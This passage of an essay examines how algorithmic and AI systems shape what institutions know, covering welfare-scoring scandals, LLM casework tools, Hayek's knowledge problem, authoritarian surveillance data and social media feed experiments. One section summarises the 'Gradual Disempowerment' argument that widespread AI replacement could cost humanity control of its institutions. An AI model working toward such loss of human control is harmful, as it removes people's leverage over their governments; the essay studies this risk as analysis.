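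A harsh reading of the law then turned small errors into large debts. If a parent received €10,000 and couldn't show that she had fully paid her own contribution of a few hundred euros, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. It refused many parents a payment plan because it had classed them as deliberate or grossly negligent. An official who looked for a mistake in a flagged file had a fair chance of finding one, and the large debt that resulted made the mistake look like serious fraud. Files that the score didn't flag received less scrutiny, so the authority learned less about mistakes in them.

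The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also targeted entire childcare agencies on suspicion of fraud. In a case that began in 2014, they stopped the benefits of some 300 families who used one agency, many of them with a second nationality. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and it is hard to tell how many of them officials singled out because of the score.

People outside the authority exposed the error. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, kept pressing their cases. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the 300 families. One of the authority's own lawyers advised it that year to compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament then uncovered more. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government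 resigned the following month.

The courts acted differently in the two scandals. Australian tribunal members saw the flaw early, but the departments ignored them. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. An agency that only counted successful appeals would have seen few signs of trouble in either country.

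The Australian rule was also much easier to expose. Anyone who knew about the division by 26 could show by hand that it produced false debts. To find bias in the Dutch model, an investigator needed its inputs and many applicants' scores, which no single parent had. An outsider therefore needs more access to correct a learned system than a fixed one, even when both make the same number of mistakes.

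### Language models in the casework

LLMs can take over tasks that neither of those systems could, such as reading an interview, sorting contracts or drafting a rule. Britain's Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. According to the department's own evaluation, published in April 2025, the tool saved officials 23 minutes per case. A second tool, which searches official notes on conditions in other countries, saved 37 minutes. The department removed 9% of the interview summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

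An official still decides the claim, but she may now learn about it mainly from the summary. If the summary leaves out a date that explains an apparent contradiction, she may conclude that the applicant is lying. The time saved does not show whether decisions became better or worse.

Regime changes in the literal sense, where a government falls, also often affect asylum decisions. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria in December 2024, and within days Britain paused decisions on Syrian claims because it was unclear what the country's new rulers would do. A model with an earlier training cutoff would have learned from thousands of documents about persecution by a government that no longer existed. The search tool reduces this problem by drawing on the department's notes, but it can't be more current than they are.

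In early 2025 a software engineer on the US government's cost-cutting team wrote a program that used an LLM to label Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as dispensable or not. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model's output valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The program flagged over 2,000 contracts. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any, and the engineer said nobody should act on the output without checking it.

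Even a careful review of the flagged contracts would have caught only some of the program's errors. Staff could remove a useful contract from the list, but they had less reason to look for wasteful ones the program had missed.

Some agencies have started to draft rules with LLMs. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments, which gives outsiders a chance to catch errors. That protection weakens if the agency also uses an LLM to summarise the comments, because a model that overlooks a problem when drafting the rule could also overlook the comments that point it out.

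These examples show what agencies are trying but not how common it is, and the American inventories of AI uses don't settle that either.

### Who prepares the file

In all of these cases, a minister or another person remained formally responsible. Niu argues that real power can still move to the person or system that prepares the papers. He uses examples from imperial China to distinguish the right to decide from the capacity to process the information a decision requires.

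In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he alone would rule. He and his successors faced more reports from the provinces than one person could read. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a suggested reply to each report. The emperor could approve the suggestion in red ink or write his own answer, but writing his own meant working through the case from the beginning. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved what the secretaries proposed.

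In an earlier example from the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who started as messengers between the emperor and his generals came to decide which reports he saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine could not affect his decision to approve a military campaign if it arrived afterward.

Niu compares the eunuchs to the search step in many LLM systems. This step converts a question and every document on file into lists of numbers, measures how close each document is to the question, and gives the model only the closest few. Suppose an official asks about the accuracy of income averaging, and the system retrieves five documents from an archive of 10,000. Policy papers that use the phrase "income averaging" will probably rank near the top, but a caseworker's email saying that "people are getting bills for money they never owed" may not be retrieved.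 The official can see that the answer rests on five documents but cannot see what the rest contained.

Even a conscientious official might stop checking drafts if checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose that checking a draft against the original papers takes 20 minutes, and that signing a wrong one creates five hours of extra work for her office. Checking saves time on average only if more than 20 / 300, or 6.7%, of drafts are wrong. If she has learned from experience that only 3% are wrong, she saves time by signing without checking. If the law then changes and 30% of drafts are wrong, checking would save time, but she can only discover that by checking. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants, which doesn't fall on her office.

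A more reliable system can make an agency slower to notice a regime change, because people stop checking a system that works well in normal times. This can happen without anyone's bad intentions, but it depends on checking being laborious. An LLM could reduce that work by linking each statement in a summary to the relevant line of the transcript. The Home Office evidently considered such references important, since it removed summaries that lacked them.

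Niu also looks for evidence of the problem in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. He compares an index of online public services with the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures. A rise of 0.1 in a country's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database listed any incident there the following year. Where there were incidents, the index did not predict how many.

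Niu suggests that well-organised digital administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them. But a country might have fewer reported failures because it makes fewer mistakes, and Niu accepts that his data can't rule this out. His main estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a second version passes it but uses only six countries. The Dutch and Australian scandals are better evidence for his argument, because inquiries there established both that failures happened and how long they stayed hidden.

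### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The Robodebt inquiries relied on officials who could be questioned, and the court cases relied on lawyers willing to bring them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if AI replaced so many people that institutions no longer depended on them, humanity could lose control of its future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

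Their argument about governments runs as follows.

1. Citizens influence the state openly, through elections and consultations. They also influence it because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and people who mostly obey the law without force.
2. That need has given rulers practical reasons to treat people well. A state that wants a skilled workforce pays for schools, and one that wants willing soldiers may have to grant them rights.
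3. AI could supply much of the revenue, the administration and the policing instead.
4. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would lose less by doing so.

Competition would push governments to automate. A ministry that insists on human caseworkers will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in command of its defences may fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The state would then no longer depend for its revenue on its citizens, who would rely on it for their living.

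Their main real-world comparison is with rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The comparison supports the argument but has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. A government's dependence on its citizens may matter more for building such institutions than for keeping them.

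Robodebt fits the argument only partly. The people who received the letters had little economic power, and the government could ignore them for years with few consequences for itself. But the scheme continued even though humans staffed every level of the departments. Some staff objected and others concealed the problem. The scheme ended because the government could not evade a legal duty in court, and that duty did not depend on how much tax the claimants paid. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an explicit form of influence. They worry that explicit influence will weaken too, once the people who exercise it have less bargaining power.

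A government that depends on its citizens for money and soldiers also learns how they are faring. Income tax receipts fall in a recession, and fewer people volunteer for the army when they are discontented. If machines provided the money and did the fighting, these signals would fade even if officials still wanted to serve the public. Officials would need to rely on surveys, complaints or journalists instead.

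Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out how people would react. In his reading, it includes only feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using their profits to lobby for weaker rules. Societies also produce feedback that counters the problem, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, or when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

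He also doubts that change would be uniform. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese government controls both its companies and public debate much more tightly. AI would therefore spread at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely. People could also compare countries. If one automated its benefits system and a neighbour didn't, published figures could show a difference in their error rates.

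Jedlička's critique is stronger against the prediction of a smooth decline than against the reasoning about incentives. He does not dispute that states serve people partly because states need them. His historical evidence is mixed, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. He also allows that the decline could be gradual for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

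Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider resistance, suggesting that governments with AI surveillance could detect and suppress unrest before it became a threat. Jedlička thinks this assumes too much, because it treats the public as passive while the surveillance is being built.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, and screenwriters could win concessions in 2023 because studios could not yet make films and series without them. If people organise while institutions still depend on their work, they can secure legal rights that outlast that dependence, as Norway's democracy survived the arrival of oil money. If they wait until AI has replaced them, they will have to rely on courts and elections alone. Gradual change makes waiting more likely, because each step affects only one office or profession, and people employed elsewhere may see little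 reason to object.

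## Can an AI planner learn what prices and local people know?

A government that ran the economy would have to notice when conditions changed, even if it no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central authority could do this well, because knowledge of changes is scattered among the people who deal with them. He was answering economists who thought a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy.

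Hayek argued that economic problems arise only from change. If everything went as expected, a good plan would stay good. But machines stand idle, suppliers fail to deliver and ships sail half empty, and often only someone nearby finds out in time to act. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and whose knowledge of a particular ship is useless once it has sailed.

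Statistics leave out most of this local detail. National totals are fairly steady partly because people keep making small adjustments, as when one supplier steps in for another, so a planner who saw only the total could conclude that little was happening. Statisticians also have to lump together things that differ in place or quality. For example, a total of 500 tonnes of coal in stock doesn't show that a flooded railway line has cut off 400 of them from the power station that needs them. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

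### How a price passes on a change

Local people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices gave them enough of this information. He used the example of tin becoming scarce. Suppose tin costs $20,000 a tonne and users buy 100 tonnes a month. A flood then shuts a mine that produces 10 of those tonnes, and buyers bid up the price of the remaining 90.

1. At $21,000, a pewter workshop that uses 6 tonnes switches to another metal.
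2. At $23,000, a cannery that uses 20 tonnes finds glass jars just as cheap. It moves enough of its production to glass to save the other 4 tonnes.
3. Solder makers, who have no good substitute, pay the higher price and carry on.

The workshop and the cannery don't need to know about the flood. They would do the same if a new electronics factory had started buying 10 tonnes a month. To get the same result, a planner would have to know what each user could switch to and at what cost, which the users themselves may not have worked out before the price rose.

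Hayek thought it very significant that users didn't need to know the cause. But the cause can show how long a change will last. The cannery shouldn't buy machinery for filling jars if the mine will reopen in three months, but it probably should if the mine has closed for good. Today's price could be the same in both cases. Prices for delivery next year would help only if some traders have looked into the cause, and traders who share the same errors add few independent opinions.

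### Computing a plan

The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price wherever demand exceeded supply. In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, he wrote that computers had made this much simpler. He claimed that a computer could solve the economy's equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a slow calculating device from before the electronic age. He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, but computers can now handle much more complex problems than they could then. In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) argued that planners could solve even millions of equations.

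Getting true and current numbers into the equations is a separate problem. Suppose a country needs 100 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal for final use. Mining a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal. The plan must satisfy

steel = 100 + 0.1 × coal

coal = 50 + 0.5 × steel

The steelworks manager wants spare coal in case deliveries are late, so she reports that she needs 0.6 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel.

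| Coal per tonne of steel | Planned steel | Planned coal | Coal the steelworks doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 110.5 | 105.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 (reported) | 111.7 | 117.0 | 11.2 |

The country mines 11% more coal than it needs, and nearly all of the excess piles up at the steelworks. A faster computer would not correct this error in the plan.

Managers may also hide how much their factories can produce. If a factory that beats its target gets a higher target next year, a manager who could make 120 tractors may make 105 and call that the limit. A model trained on the factory's records, which never exceed 105, will learn the wrong limit. Firms in a market hide information too, but a firm that overstates how much tin it needs has to pay for the extra tin.

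AI can reduce this problem if it measures something that the manager doesn't control. For example, software that estimates harvests from satellite photographs could have shown that the figures from China's provinces under Mao were inflated. But a photograph can't show how many tractors a factory could make at full effort.

### What AI adds

*AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case by letting a headquarters process more information and by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere. Some local knowledge is tacit, which means people use it but can't easily put it into words. An example is a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. A model can learn some of this knowledge from recordings and transcripts of experts at work.

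Their model asks who should own the assets of an organisation such as a chain of N cafés. If headquarters owns them, it can coordinate the cafés, which multiplies the value of each manager's efforts by λ. But a manager who owns her café has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could earn a share α of that value (before coordination) even without headquarters. Suppose that the managers are alike, their knowledge can move to headquarters, and headquarters can keep track of K cafés at once. Central ownership is then certain to produce more value if

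λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow only 50 of them, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by 2.4. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. But if the managers can't pass their knowledge to headquarters, local ownership does better in the model, because headquarters can't coordinate cafés it doesn't understand.

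The best evidence for this comes from shops, and most of it predates modern AI. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each shop should mix dough and when it should hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the market share of the four largest American retail firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, though better information was probably only one reason.

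Retail suits central control unusually well. Sales records are current and hard to fake, because shoppers spend their own money. But they leave out customers who left because the shop didn't have what they wanted. Walmart also buys its goods at prices that emerge from the decisions of many other firms, and it loses customers if it misjudges them. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have neither those prices nor the risk of losing customers to correct its mistakes. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

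Goldfarb adds that knowledge could also flow to local people. A restaurant owner often lacks skills that a large chain keeps at headquarters, such as forecasting demand and managing stock. If AI supplied these skills cheaply, she could combine them with what she knows about her street. Hayek's person on the spot would then be better informed without handing any decisions to a planner. This depends on AI remaining widely available, which Goldfarb expects if several developers continue to compete.

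Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that models can fail in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, when quick reactions are especially valuable. A regime change often brings both conditions, so their case for central control is weakest when an institution most needs to notice something new. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. That seems likely for rare situations, since a better model needs fewer examples. Misreporting seems less likely to shrink, because a café manager who expects software to learn her methods and then take over her decisions has a good reason to withhold some of those methods.

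### What official categories leave out

Hayek was concerned with knowledge that never reaches the centre. The American political scientist James C. Scott added that states reshape what they govern until it fits their records. He called this making society "legible", or reducing it to categories that officials can count and compare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) summarises his warning that such simplifications inevitably conflict with local knowledge and human behaviour.

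German forestry is Scott's best-known example. From the late eighteenth century, officials who valued forests mainly for timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first planting grew well, partly because the old forest had left rich soil, but later plantings grew worse. The foresters recorded wood but not undergrowth, insects or fungi, so the damage showed up in the official figures only when the timber began to grow poorly, decades after the cause.

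AI could make records less crude. An LLM can read a farmer's letter or a caseworker's notes, so an agency doesn't have to decide in advance which boxes to put on a form. But agencies often still decide by assigning each case to a category. During the pandemic, China's Health Code system reduced each person's risk of infection to green, yellow or red, and the colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, during a banking crisis, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone who relied on those codes would have mistaken the depositors for a health risk.

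### Citizens who censor themselves

A government that punishes dissent makes its own data worse. Suppose that in a city of 1,000 people, 300 oppose the government. All 700 supporters post about politics, but only one opponent in ten dares to, so 30 of the 730 people posting, or about 4%, are critical. Opposition then doubles to 600, and a crackdown cuts the share of opponents who speak up to 3%. Now 18 of the 418 people posting are critical, which is still about 4%. Data from a thousand similar cities would only make that estimate of 4% more precise. An analyst might notice that fewer people were posting, but couldn't tell whether they had stopped out of fear or boredom.

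Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the authoritarian data problem and tested it on Chinese censorship in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang scored 10 million posts from the social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive content. Censorship AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises. Adding more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

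It is unclear how much of the gap such foreign data can close. Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that foreign data doesn't make up for the bias in domestic data, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. That is compatible with Yang's result, since foreign posts could help a good deal and still leave many phrases undetected. LLMs may have narrowed the gap since Yang's experiment, because many learn from text from all over the world.

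Yang measured how well AI identifies posts that a censor would want to remove, which is only indirect evidence of how well rulers understand the public. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made the broader argument in Foreign Affairs in 2022, replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that AI might turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into a strength. In their view, officials whose careers depend on the figures will manipulate them, and a model trained on those figures will repeat the errors. An autocracy might then act on its model's errors and treat the resulting data as confirmation. Democracies have biased models too, but critics there can expose such a feedback loop more easily.

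Farrell calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and Yang's work a proper test of a similar idea. Some rulers also know they are badly informed. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read, to learn what people won't say in public. These methods can provide an independent signal if people trust them enough to answer honestly.

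Searching a whole population for dissidents also produces many false alarms, because dissidents are so rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a system that is 99% accurate where one person in 10,000 is a threat to the regime. Among a million people, it would find 99 of the 100 threats and also flag about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more threats. They conclude that better AI can't remove this dilemma, and that China's government swings between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

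If the police checked the list against a second, equally accurate source with independent errors, about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people would remain on it. But the errors may well not be independent. For example, an activist who writes in code and leaves her phone at home will evade both the software that reads posts and the software that tracks phones.

### Evidence that surveillance detects unrest

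There is also good evidence that rulers can learn a lot from social media. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. Millions of them discussed protests, strikes or explicit allegations of corruption. Such posts helped predict specific protests and which officials would later be charged with corruption. Qin and colleagues call social media "effective tools for surveillance". Places with higher Weibo use had more strikes and protests but not more large-scale conflicts. One possible explanation is that officials dealt with small protests before they grew.

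These posts existed because censorship was incomplete. Chinese censors at the time were more likely to remove posts that might bring people onto the streets than posts that merely criticised officials. This selective censorship may be a ruler's best answer to Yang's problem, since it leaves complaints visible while making it harder for people to organise. The ruler learns less, though, if people can't tell which complaints are safe and so stop complaining.

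Other evidence concerns control more than knowledge. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* describes research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that police in areas of China with more unrest later bought more facial-recognition AI. They argue that the technology helps to suppress dissent. But the purchases followed the unrest, so they don't show that police had anticipated it. Karpa (2026), *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan in which people were less willing to express political views when they believed the state was watching. Karpa concludes that this makes the regime more stable, though by Yang's reasoning it also leaves the regime less informed.

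A regime can survive without understanding its citizens. Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to enforce its dress code after the 2022 protests. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people still took to the streets in all 31 provinces in January 2026, and the government stayed in power through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Better information might have let the government respond to the anger earlier, through concessions or arrests.

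China's protests against pandemic lockdowns in 2022 also grew despite extensive surveillance, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave a text filter nothing to match. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks. It had not changed the policy in time to prevent the protests, whatever it had learned from its data.

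The Chinese state still relies partly on people for this work. PRIO describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, and Law reports that human reviewers still make the final decision on ambiguous posts. A committee member can hear a complaint in a stairwell that nobody would put in writing, although she may soften it before passing it on. Employing people like her is expensive, and a Taiwanese research institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. If Beijing replaced some of these workers with AI to save money, it would depend more on what people dare to write.

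## Do social media feeds fix beliefs in place?

The posts that officials in Beijing study are also a source of news for ordinary people, and nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of them. On most platforms, software decides which posts each person sees. If it picks posts mainly because the reader clicked on similar ones before, it is less likely to show a post about something new.

### How a feed ranks posts

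A ranking algorithm scores each post that a user could see and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The usual method has four steps.

1. Predict the chance that this user will react to the post in each of several ways, such as liking it, reposting it or replying. A model bases these predictions on the user's past behaviour and on how other people have reacted.
2. Multiply each chance by a weight that the company has chosen for that reaction.
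3. Add up the results.
4. Sort the posts by their totals.

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published a set of weights it used to rank posts. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5. A report to moderators counted for −369, so even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a report took 0.37 off a post's score. The weights have probably changed since.

For example, a woman might often reply to posts about parking charges in her town. One such post competes for a place in her feed with a report that the town's largest factory will close, a subject she has never clicked on.

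| | Parking charges | Factory closure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Predicted chance of a repost | 2% | 2% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 4% | 2% |
| Score | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The parking post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.61 and easily ranks first. The low prediction for the closure may be wrong, since she might have a lot to say about news that affects half her street. But the algorithm has no record of her reacting to anything similar, and it won't get one if it never shows her such posts. The lender that refused a whole group of applicants had the same problem.

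Giving more weight to recent posts can reverse the order. Suppose a post's score halves every six hours, the parking post is 12 hours old and the closure report is one hour old. Their scores become 0.61 × 0.25 = 0.15 and 0.31 × 0.89 = 0.28, so the closure report ranks first. However, this rewards any recent post, whatever its subject. A new complaint about parking, also an hour old, would score 0.54 and rank above the closure report.

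Another way is to try out unfamiliar subjects on purpose. The algorithm could add a bonus of 1 / √n to each score, where n is the number of similar posts the user has already seen. If she has seen 400 posts about parking and four about local employers, the bonuses are 0.05 and 0.5, and the totals are 0.66 and 0.81. The post about the closure then ranks first, even against a fresh parking post. If she ignores five such posts, the bonus shrinks to 0.33 and the parking post ranks first again. The experiment shows her only a handful of posts that may bore her. But doing this for every unfamiliar subject could make the feed noticeably duller, so a company that earns its money from people's attention has a reason to do it sparingly.

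### Hostility, variety and delay

People who worry about feeds often have different harms in mind. Polarisation means political groups move further apart in their opinions or in their feelings about each other. Researchers call hostility towards the other party affective polarisation. Loss of variety means people see fewer sources, subjects or viewpoints. Delay means they learn of a new event later than they otherwise would.

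Any of these can happen without the others. The mayor's supporters and opponents in the factory town could hate each other and still all hear about the closure within an hour. They could also get along well and each follow a dozen news sources, yet hear about it a week late because none of those sources covered it.

Delay has the most direct effect on whether people miss a regime change. Polarisation can add to the delay, because someone who despises the other side may dismiss a true report from that side. A wider variety of sources helps only if the extra sources don't share the same blind spots.

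### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

Around the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of experiments with outside academics. The academics had the final say over what they wrote, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the project, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous.

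*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that bears most directly on ranking. The researchers moved a random group of users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and kept the rest on the normal algorithm. The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

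On Facebook, the chronological feed drew 48.1% of its content from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% for the algorithmic feed, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The share from sources on the opposing side was also lower, at 18.7% compared with 20.7%. People with the chronological feed saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. They also spent much less time on both platforms.

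Even so, the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, turnout or knowledge of the election and recent news. The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce both polarisation and knowledge. The study may have found no significant effect because three months is too short, or because participants' friends still had the normal algorithm, which influenced the posts those friends shared. The effects of seeing fewer uncivil posts and more untrustworthy ones could also have cancelled out.

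Another experiment in the series shows why it helps to consider variety and polarisation separately. For the same three months, researchers cut the content some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This did not detectably change any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation. However, most of the replacement content leaned neither way, so the users did not see much more from the other side.

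While the chronological experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, the measures aimed to slow the spread of viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more strictly. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the changes altered the feed Guess and colleagues used as their baseline. In a separate dataset from Meta, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

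Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Assuming the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, the gap would normally have been roughly 32% if they applied only from election day, or 22% if they applied throughout the experiment. The true figure could lie outside this range, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and some of the changes may have affected chronological feeds too. The exact dates when most of the changes took effect are not public.

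The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less than it weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. But it also means that the study compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. The normal one might have had a larger effect on participants.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things about what people see, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

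An LLM checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and biased judgement of political facts. It flagged posts with at least four of these features. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers ran two experiments side by side for a week. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feeds of a random group of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added extra flagged posts to the feeds of a random group. Exposure to flagged posts was 91% lower in the first group and 23% higher in the second than among people whose feeds stayed the same.

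Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the end, those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of growth in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so the true effects could be very small or about twice as large.

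About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Northeastern Global News reported that the extension didn't delete anything, and people who scrolled far enough could still find the demoted posts. Participants showed no significant change in how long they spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts, although a larger study might have detected a small drop.

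This is good evidence that ranking affects hostility, but weaker evidence that feeds fix attitudes in place, because feelings moved in both directions within a week. Anger and sadness also changed while people scrolled, by roughly four to five points out of 100, but the difference was gone in the survey afterwards. The researchers did not follow participants long enough to see whether the change in warmth lasted.

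### Turning the algorithm on and off

If feeds entrench beliefs, the effects of an algorithm should remain after people stop using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports the experiment closest to testing this. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

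| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

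Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The switch-off comparison included about three times as many people, so a reversal of the same size would almost certainly have been visible.

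A possible explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users posts from accounts they didn't follow, including those of conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Posts from those accounts then appeared in the chronological feed as well. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the chronological feed came to contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it did for those who had never switched. If this explanation is right, turning off the algorithm would leave much of its influence in place, because users would still follow the accounts it had led them to.

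But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had been using it before the study began. Compared with them, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older on average, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they could not rule out the effects of traits they hadn't measured. Someone who goes to the trouble of choosing a chronological feed may also react differently to new content. To settle the matter, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for a group of people and then switch it off again for a random half of them.

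The experiment shows that switching the algorithm off did not reverse opinions in people who already used it, and it gives a plausible reason. It does not prove that the algorithm had caused those opinions and then fixed them in place. Switching the algorithm on changed opinions about a war and a criminal investigation within seven weeks, which does not fit the idea that feeds only confirm what people already think. The experiment did not test whether the new opinions were better informed.

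The result also changes the interpretation of the Facebook experiment, which tested only the effect of switching Meta's algorithm off, because its participants had normally used it. If the algorithm had already shaped their friendships, subscriptions and opinions, three months without it might not have changed much. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* also notes that the Meta results don't rule out that social media created polarisation in the past.

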